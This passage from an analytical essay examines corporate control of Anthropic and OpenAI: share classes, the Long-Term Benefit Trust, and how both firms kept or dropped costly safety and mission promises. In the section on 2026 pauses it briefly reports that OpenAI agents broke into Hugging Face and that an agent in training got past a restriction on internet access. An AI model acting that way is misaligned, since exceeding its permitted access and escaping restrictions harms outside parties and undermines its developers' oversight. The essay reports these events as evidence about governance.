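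Even so, a public official can enforce OpenAI's mission but not Anthropic's, so Axios' ranking seems wrong. The attorneys general made OpenAI abandon a plan that its executives and investors wanted, while Musk's private lawsuit failed because he had brought it too late. But the attorneys general are a limited safeguard, because they are elected politicians with many other duties. They stepped in over a change of ownership that lawyers had debated in public for months, whereas an unsafe launch might be over before they heard of it.

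### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and US regulators declared the registration effective on 18 November. The company sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion, and some existing shareholders sold another 24 million (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It told them it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported. It also declined to assure them that it would achieve that benefit. These warnings make it hard for a shareholder to complain that Anthropic misled her if it gives up profit for its mission, or if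 it neglects the mission to make money.

Anthropic has five classes of shares. The descriptions below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
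| F | One share, held by a company the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |

Only Class A and Class N shares entitle their holders to profits. The founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, but their single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined. The founders decide by majority how to vote it. If they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. If only three were left, two people could control most of the general vote at one of the world's most valuable companies.

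Anthropic's stated reason in the filing is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This may be true of these seven people, who have stayed together since leaving OpenAI. But shareholders sometimes want a company to be more careful than its founder does, and an arrangement that protects founders from greedy investors also protects them from these shareholders. The Straits Times mentions that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings.

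### What the Trust can do, and who can overrule it

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The Trust had four trustees and one vacant seat when Anthropic published the prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic intended the trustees to include experts on AI safety, and Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was an early trustee. None of the present four became known for work in that field. Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

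According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors. Before the listing, the board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, and the Trust could fill the other four seats. It had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, but its fourth seat was empty in early October.

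The empty seat mattered because the Trust's three directors could only tie with the other three, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. The Trust had the right to a majority and wasn't using it. Even after the listing, the Trust elects most of the directors, and the founders' share normally determines who fills the other seats.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could also overrule the Trust, changing it or its powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and noted in May 2026 that its full details were not public. A writer known as loops found no such provision in the certificate of incorporation and reasoned that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. According to Mowshowitz, the new structure lets the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The employees vote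 through their Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that once the founders' special share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with members serving staggered three-year terms. Anyone who won every election would need two years to replace most of a seven-member board. If the Trust's share passed to a holder not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but these only require them to balance public benefit against other interests.

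Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust has so much power over its board. Controlled companies don't have to limit their nominating committees to independent directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on its committee. She may nominate excellent people, but the Trust was meant to keep the board independent, and its power has allowed an executive to help choose the board's members.

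The law also requires Anthropic to report on its own progress. The company published a Public Benefit Report in October 2026. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei said she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress on faith, but readers have to take much of it on faith because a PBC chooses the standards for its report and doesn't have to let an independent auditor check it. The report is still useful because it makes the company's claims public. An employee who knows that one of them is false can challenge a specific statement, and investors who relied on it may have grounds to sue.

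### A disputed launch

Suppose the directors chosen by the Trust want to delay a new model for six months because of an alarming test, and Dario Amodei wants to launch it. If the board has seven members and all four of the Trust's choices vote for the delay, they win four to three. They could also dismiss Amodei if he refused to comply. If one of the four trusts Amodei's judgement more than the test and votes with him, Amodei wins four to three. If one of the four seats is empty, the vote is tied, and under the rules in force before the listing Amodei would have decided the matter himself.

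If the founders lose the vote, they can't use their 50.1% to remove the directors who defeated them, because only the Trust can do that. They would need to persuade employees to help them overrule the Trust. The employees would have to decide whether to keep a safeguard that was holding down the value of their own shares. Giving more votes to those who have pledged more to charity probably favors people who care about more than money, but their chosen charities would also receive less if the delay lowered the share price.

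The founders could also threaten to leave. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at his company, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust couldn't remove the chief executive or any other employee. This was true of the trustees themselves, but directors they elect can dismiss the chief executive, and the trustees are now entitled to elect a majority of the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed the Trust, told TheWrap that she could see a similar crisis happening there, and her view now looks more accurate than Israel's.

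If instead the founders want the delay and investors want the launch, the investors can't force the launch. Their votes can't reach 50%, they can't replace the board, and a lawsuit would fail if the directors had considered the matter properly. Anthropic's structure works best in this case, which could matter a great deal because a pension fund that knows nothing about AI may well demand a launch that the founders think is dangerous.

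The immune-system argument is about a different disagreement, in which the founders and directors agree to launch but the staff object. Anthropic's employees have a legal say in whether to keep the people guarding the mission, but Class E shares carry no vote on launches. Staff could protest or contact a regulator, and those with $2 million in shares could sue, but nobody would have to give in to them.

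### The criticism that money wins

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way a decent company can become indecent even though most of its owners disapprove. Suppose a share in a chemical company is worth $100 if the company treats its waste and $110 if it dumps the waste in a river. Most shareholders would rather lose $15 a share than be responsible for the dumping, so they would vote against it. A buyer who plans to dump the waste then offers $105 a share to anyone who will sell. A small shareholder doesn't expect her own choice to decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for the river. If she refuses, she may end up with a minority stake under an owner who has no reason to treat her well, so she sells, as does almost everyone else.

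This can't easily happen at Anthropic, because a buyer could acquire every Class A share and still lose every general vote. The Harvard Law Review's note on amoral drift argues that money can still influence a company through superstakeholders such as employees and suppliers, and concludes that the drift may be "inevitable". Other scholars whom Fried and Reiter cite reach similar conclusions. Gad Weiss points out that investors who pay in stages can demand less attention to safety before each payment, and that founders can use their importance to the company to demand the same.

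Anthropic's contracts with suppliers give this criticism some force. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that the company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it can't cancel. That is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Anthropic's sales were growing fast enough to cover these payments, but a board considering a long delay would have to take into account that most of them would still be due. Although Google and Amazon have few or no votes as shareholders, Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion with each of them.

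But "inevitable" is too strong. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share sale added $79 billion. Ignoring whatever it has earned or spent since June, that would cover more than three years of those cloud bills without any revenue. It can afford to delay a model by six months if its leaders want to. In the Harvard Law Review's main example, Altman's return to OpenAI, directors defied enormous financial interests and lost, whereas "drift" usually suggests a board that never tries.

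### The criticism that guardians do harm

Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may give in to money, but worry more that they will do too much. A mission guardian at these companies answers to nobody, and an employer can't reward her for success because nobody can measure how much she has benefited society. If her judgement is poor, she may harm both investors and the mission, which they call "double trouble". They found three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that had let self-appointed guardians override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit.

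Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it famous for progressive politics. Unilever, a multinational consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to leave the social mission and the integrity of the brand to an independent board whose members would choose their own successors. Unilever controlled finance and operations. For about twenty years, Unilever and the board settled their disagreements in private.

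In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, customers organised boycotts, and the two sides went to court. During the dispute, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The board had therefore helped to make permanent the sales that its directors considered contrary to their mission.

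Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman in the same category. They conclude that investors are wise to want a way to remove guardians, such as the one at Anthropic, and predict that few companies will choose guardians whom nobody can remove. They also doubt that one or two guarded companies would help society much, since other companies would take the profitable opportunities that the guarded ones refused.

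Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule, as Fried and Reiter recognise. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. And the Ben & Jerry's case can support the opposite conclusion about power, that guardians may cause the most trouble when they have enough power to start a fight but not enough to win it. The directors could announce the end of the licence but didn't control the operations, so Unilever could reverse their decision. If the directors had fully controlled the company, they would have got what they wanted, at great cost to Unilever. OpenAI's directors also had less power than they appeared to, because the staff could leave.

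The possible harms differ too. A needless dispute over ice cream cost Unilever's shareholders billions. If guardians at an AI company prevented a catastrophe by stopping a launch, that might outweigh many expensive mistakes. Fried and Reiter accept that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity, and they don't claim to know whether society is better off if nobody can remove OpenAI's guardians.

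Ben & Jerry's also shows that such boards don't always yield to money. Its directors defied a huge parent company after two decades of working with it, though the stakes were much lower than the future of humanity. Both criticisms can still be right about different boards. Board members who are friendly with the executives and rely on them for information will tend to drift from the mission, while those who are isolated from the business are more likely to misjudge a conflict.

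### Whether guardians can be removable and reliable

Suppose an AI company's guardians block ten launches, and each delay costs shareholders $50 billion. The guardians are right about the danger in six cases and mistaken in four. The people who can remove them should do so only over the four mistakes, but if they judge by the effect on their shares, they can't tell the mistakes from the correct decisions. Requiring a larger majority for removal would protect the guardians more often, whether they were right or mistaken.

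A better rule would have to depend on something besides the share price. It could let shareholders remove guardians only after a year's delay, so that the guardians could stop a launch that alarmed them but couldn't hold up the company forever. This would work badly if the danger lasted longer than a year. The rule could instead let somebody with no shares, such as a judge or an attorney general, decide whether to remove guardians. OpenAI is closer to this, because its investors can't remove the Foundation's directors but the attorneys general can take them to court. An official would be harder to tempt with money than a shareholder, but would also know less about AI and face political pressure.

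Anthropic has given part of the decision to employees, who know more about its models than any judge and own shares that could lose value if there is a delay. If the founders need employees' votes to overrule the Trust, employees who think the Trust is right can protect it by refusing. They would be voting against the founders, and probably against their own financial interests, because of a test result that their colleagues disagreed about.

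## Decisions in which the mission was costly

The law lets the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic put the mission ahead of profit but rarely requires it, so much depends on what they choose when the two conflict. The last premise of the immune-system argument is that its other premises still hold when the aim is costly. Both companies have made promises that later became expensive, and what they did next is the best available test of this premise.

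### Telling mission from self-interest

A decision is evidence that a company follows its mission only if a self-interested company would probably have chosen differently. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to follow its mission or its self-interest. The company then has to choose between keeping a promise and making more money. She expects a company that follows its mission to keep the promise 70% of the time, and a self-interested one to keep it 20% of the time. If the company keeps it, her odds that it follows its mission rise by a factor of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 78%. If keeping the promise had cost nothing, both kinds of company would have kept it and she would have learned nothing.

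Keeping a promise that looks costly often benefits the company too, for example by protecting its reputation, preventing lawsuits, keeping its technology secure or pleasing its customers. If these benefits would lead a self-interested company to keep the promise half the time, then keeping it raises the odds that the company is driven by its mission by a factor of only 1.4, and the probability reaches 58%.

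The same reasoning applies to broken promises. With the original figures, the probability that the mission guides the company falls to 27% after a broken promise. But someone who believes that a careful company must stay at the frontier may break a promise for the mission's sake. If a company that follows its mission would break a promise 60% of the time, the probability falls only to 43%. When the mission can justify either keeping or breaking a promise, both choices are weaker evidence of whether it guides the company.

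The relevant cost is the one the company expected when it made the decision, even if the decision later turned out to be profitable. Outsiders see only some of the company's decisions. Executives may have dropped a product because it was dangerous, or skipped a test because it was slow, without disclosing either.

Dario Amodei has claimed that at many points Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

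### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Probably the most expensive promise either company has made is in OpenAI's Charter, which says OpenAI will stop competing with and start assisting a careful project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would then be giving up its own attempt to build AGI first, which its investors funded. It has never announced that it is doing this for any project.

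The Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Even with that specific threshold, the Charter leaves it to OpenAI to estimate the chance, decide what counts as AGI, and judge whether the other project is careful and shares OpenAI's values.

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, found no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI compares machines with people on economically valuable work, and Google on most cognitive tasks. Daniela Amodei has suggested that some current models may already be a kind of AGI, since Claude writes code about as well as Anthropic's top engineers. Fletcher and Khan also describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and warn that such a threshold may reward the companies for delaying and for being vague about what their models can do. They were writing about a commercial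 contract, but the Charter creates a similar incentive, because an OpenAI executive who agreed that Anthropic was about to build AGI would be making the case for helping it.

The innocent explanation for OpenAI's inaction is that nobody has met the condition. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so OpenAI can reasonably deny that a rival will build AGI first. The promise is weak in the close race that OpenAI feared, because each company can believe it is ahead and conclude that it doesn't have to help another.

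OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. They were trying to resolve a crisis at their own company and had not concluded that Anthropic was close to AGI, so the promise remains untested. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls the authority to halt AI systems "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has ever used or tested it, and the same is true of this promise.

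### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a safety team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years. OpenAI closed the team about ten months later, in May 2024.

The wording of this promise allowed OpenAI to give the team much less than a fifth of everything it had, though people often remember it as a full fifth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would have owed the team 20 units over four years, or five a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, the team's share would have been 5% in the first year, less than 2% in the second and about 0.2% in the fourth. These figures are invented, but they show that a fixed amount becomes easier to provide as a company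 grows.

Even so, the team had trouble getting what it needed, as Leike complained when he resigned. OpenAI could argue that product sales paid for safety research, or that other teams could do the work better, but it had decided how much it could spare when it made the pledge. Poor planning and a shortage of chips may also have contributed. None of these explanations suggests that the mission took priority, and the record is hard to square with putting safety first when resources are scarce.

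The company was able to break its word without anyone announcing it. Each week, a manager could have a sensible reason to give chips to a product team and postpone the safety team's request until the next week.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024, Altman told an audience at Harvard that combining advertising with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort". In January 2026, OpenAI announced personalised advertisements in ChatGPT. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) treats the reversal as typical of voluntary principles, which he thinks last until they become inconvenient.

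Altman's remarks were a weaker commitment than the pledge of computing power, because calling advertising a last resort left OpenAI room to adopt it. OpenAI also presented advertising as a way to expand access, which fits its mission, since a technology can hardly benefit all of humanity if most people can't use it. Someone who can't afford a subscription may get more use out of a chatbot that advertisers pay for.

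Advertising also brings in money, so we can't tell from the decision alone which motive came first. The details of how the company advertises would be better evidence. A company that mainly wanted to widen access might refuse to use private conversations to target advertisements, even if this cost it much of the revenue. Zoë Hitzig resigned because she doubted that OpenAI would keep showing such restraint.

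The two years in which OpenAI avoided advertising aren't strong evidence of the mission's influence either. Investors were willing to cover its losses, and a chatbot without advertisements was more attractive to users. But avoiding advertising cost more with every new user who didn't pay.

### The pauses of 2026 and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did accept delays in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it announced that it had taken a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training of its most capable models, along with tests and work in which those models used tools, until it had better safeguards.

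On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the new model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reports credit the staff more clearly for this decision than for any other in which either company gave something up.

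A company with no mission might well have done the same. Customers don't want to give an agent access to their files if it ignores its instructions. OpenAI also had good reason to expect lawsuits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued it on 16 November over its testing practices. OpenAI called the suit unfair.

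The delays were also less expensive than they might seem, because OpenAI still had a new model to sell. It had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so it gave up only the extra revenue from a slightly better one. These decisions show that its leaders can stop when a danger to the public is also a danger to the company. Pausing before the attacks became public, when the main reason to stop was a warning from two employees, would have been better evidence for the mission.

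### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate. The policy is a safety framework, meaning a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic left the pledge out of the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

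If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it could have lost its position among the leading companies. Its case for the change depends on the argument for staying at the frontier, and people outside the company accept part of that argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work "while the world is no safer".

That would be more persuasive if the problem were new. Anthropic already had competitors when it first promised to pause, and anyone could have predicted that they would keep going. By February 2026, though, keeping the promise would have cost much more. Twelve days before the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Its leaders may also have learned in the meantime, for example, that rivals wouldn't make matching promises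 and that Congress wouldn't soon require them to.

Another defence is that voluntary policies let companies try out safeguards that governments can later make compulsory. A policy can do this even if the company changes it, and some of the practices that Anthropic tested may well become law. But the public was supposed to be able to rely on the promise to pause when a model was dangerous and the company badly wanted to continue.

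As far as outsiders know, Anthropic never paused training under the old rule. It removed the rule before the public could learn whether the company would have followed it. Commercial interest and Anthropic's reading of its mission both favoured the change, so the removal is moderate evidence that the mission does not act as a restraint, and weaker evidence that the company's leaders had stopped believing in the mission.

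### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

That same month, Anthropic kept a different commitment at considerable risk. The Pentagon demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and fire at targets without a human decision.

Abiri points out that these limits came from Anthropic's contract rather than from the constitution, the document on values that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The company acknowledges that the constitution doesn't cover some specialised models, including those it supplies to the military.

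In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. No American company had publicly received it before. Anthropic lost its military contracts, and other contractors may not use its products in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic's own estimate, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, is that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

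Anthropic did not refuse to take part in war. American forces used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran in March, because they had built it too deeply into classified systems to remove it quickly. Anthropic and the Pentagon describe the refusal differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic's terms also forbid using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development.

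The first rival explanation is that Anthropic refused in order to protect its reputation. It presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful AI company, and giving in to a public demand would have damaged that image. But this benefit was uncertain, and the penalty threatened sales to every company that also worked for the Pentagon. Investors valued Anthropic at about four times as much in November as in February, so the refusal clearly didn't ruin it, but its leaders couldn't have counted on that when they refused.

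Fear of liability could explain the limit on weapons without human control. Anthropic said it didn't think its technology was ready to power them, and a cautious supplier with no social aims might have said the same. Fear of liability explains the limit on surveillance less well, because language models are already good at going through huge amounts of text.

In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg offer an explanation based on the companies' structures. OpenAI's Foundation can spend the company's profits on good causes, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and other programmes, so OpenAI's leaders can present a Pentagon contract as a source of money for charity. Anthropic's Trust was set up to govern the company and has no such use for the profits, so it is harder for Anthropic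 to describe a questionable contract as serving its mission.

Their theory may explain why the refusal was easier to defend inside Anthropic. Unlike reputation, it doesn't compete with the mission as an explanation, because it is partly an account of how a mission can influence a company. Public accounts also give most of the credit to Amodei personally. Abiri thinks that legislatures should decide whether AI picks bombing targets, and that the decision shouldn't depend on one chief executive's "moral fortitude".

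OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Broadband Breakfast reported that, in principles published on 8 July, OpenAI said its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, this list includes both of Anthropic's limits and a third. If the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI, its dispute with Anthropic was probably also about something else, such as who decides whether a particular use is forbidden. OpenAI wrote that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

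A supplier gives up very little by setting a limit if the customer decides what the limit means. So OpenAI's limits will be evidence about its mission only if the Pentagon asks for something OpenAI considers forbidden and OpenAI refuses. So far, OpenAI has gained business in a market that its rival had to leave.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic in one case and found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why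 Anthropic does it".

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the two courts could reach different results without contradicting each other. The law in the San Francisco case requires a bad motive. The majority in Washington decided FASCSA doesn't, so it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought both laws require bad intent.

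On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and restricting its contractors, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

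This refusal is the best evidence that either company's mission can outweigh a large and immediate financial risk. Anthropic knew the Pentagon was angry, could have accepted vaguer wording, and was still defending its limits nine months later. But Anthropic's leaders made the decision themselves, so it provides little evidence of whether staff could have forced them to refuse.

### The call to slow down

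In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps: giving independent evaluators the access an employee has, getting companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported.

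A company that admits evaluators risks embarrassing findings, but it doesn't have to delay training any model. The other two steps would slow Anthropic down only if its competitors slowed down too, and they might help a company that was already ahead. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* noted how much money was at stake in the race, with both companies preparing to sell shares.

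On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had led to the decision. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

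The delay is modest given how fast Anthropic is working. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If it lost six weeks of a year at that speed, the other 46 would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The real loss is probably smaller, since other research can continue while pretraining waits. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because competitors are so close together.

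Anthropic also has large bills to pay while it waits. Its amended prospectus listed about $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic expects to owe about $3.1 billion a month to SpaceX's AI company, which develops a competing chatbot, once all the computers Anthropic has ordered are available. Six weeks of those payments would total more than $4 billion. But Anthropic can use the same computers to serve customers, so the delay shouldn't waste most of the money.

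Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45. But Tech Trenches pointed out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy them, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay. Anthropic had also disclosed in its October prospectus that it had recently postponed pretraining by more than a month. This was apparently the same delay, so some investors already knew about it.

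According to the prospectus, the delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model. Keeping the weights from criminals benefits the public, but it also benefits Anthropic's shareholders. The announcement may also have helped Anthropic's reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that it came as the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies.

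People outside Anthropic can't easily check the delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company's account of who can stop its work can be checked only if it includes a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. Anthropic has named its chief executive and given a month and a number of weeks. But, as Tech Trenches complained, outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see the day training begins. Independent evaluators inside the company could confirm both.

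The delay still counts slightly in Anthropic's favour. The company had told investors that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, but it postponed some work without waiting for its rivals. Amodei also wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. That would have been a greater sacrifice than the six-week delay, but Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws, so releasing it early could have exposed Anthropic to blame for attacks on its customers.

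### Anthropic's draft law

Companies can also serve or betray their missions through the laws they ask for. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of using strict rules to protect Anthropic's dominance. In October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, many critics complained instead that it was too weak.

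Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of catastrophe. The thresholds are the same as in California's SB 53, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the danger would also have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would have to report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could halt it on its own. The bill would also override state rules on audits, public disclosure of risks and the reporting of serious incidents.

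In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) complained mainly that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing proposal in the House of Representatives. He argued that the bill might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won.

The bill was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that individual states "should retain full authority to legislate" unless there was a strong federal law, as Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* observed.

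Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was less critical. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the bill "pretty reasonable" and thought its rules on auditors were better in some ways than the FRONTIER Act's. He agreed that it gave officials much less power to write rules and to shut models down in an emergency, but pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly.

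Anthropic had reason for such distrust. The administration had excluded it from Pentagon contracts and, in June, forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic therefore has reason to favour requiring a judge's approval, both for its mission and out of self-interest. A different bill could have addressed the same fear with less risk to the public by letting officials stop a model immediately and requiring a judge to confirm the order within a few days.

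Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft put ideas Anthropic had published months earlier into legal language and left out some that were too new, including Amodei's proposals on pace. He wrote that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited state or federal regulation, so Anthropic had to address their concerns. He promised clearer language on the states' powers. Mowshowitz replied that people who circulate a bill show what they will settle for.

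By late November, Amodei had gone further, opposing broad limits on state laws and calling for the government to block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. The criticism probably influenced him, though he may have planned this anyway. Safety advocates outside the company led the public objections. Mowshowitz had hurried to publish partly so that Anthropic's employees could ask questions, but it isn't publicly known how many did.

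### What separates the promises they kept

The ratings in the last column are judgements of how strongly each decision supports the claim that the mission guides the company when following it is costly.

| Decision | Cost of putting the mission first | What the company did | Best rival explanation | Support for the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: help a safer project | Its place in the race | Has not had to act, by its own judgement | Nobody has met the condition | None yet |
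| OpenAI: 20% of computing power | Fewer chips for products, for four years | Closed the team after ten months | Poor planning, scarce chips | Counts against |
| OpenAI: avoid advertising | Growing revenue every year | Introduced advertisements | Wider access for people who don't pay | Counts slightly against |
| OpenAI: pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra | Weeks of training and a product launch | Paused and shelved the model | Customers, lawsuits, publicity | Weak |
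| Anthropic: pause without safeguards | Its place in the race | Dropped the pledge | A lone pause might not make the world safer | Counts against |
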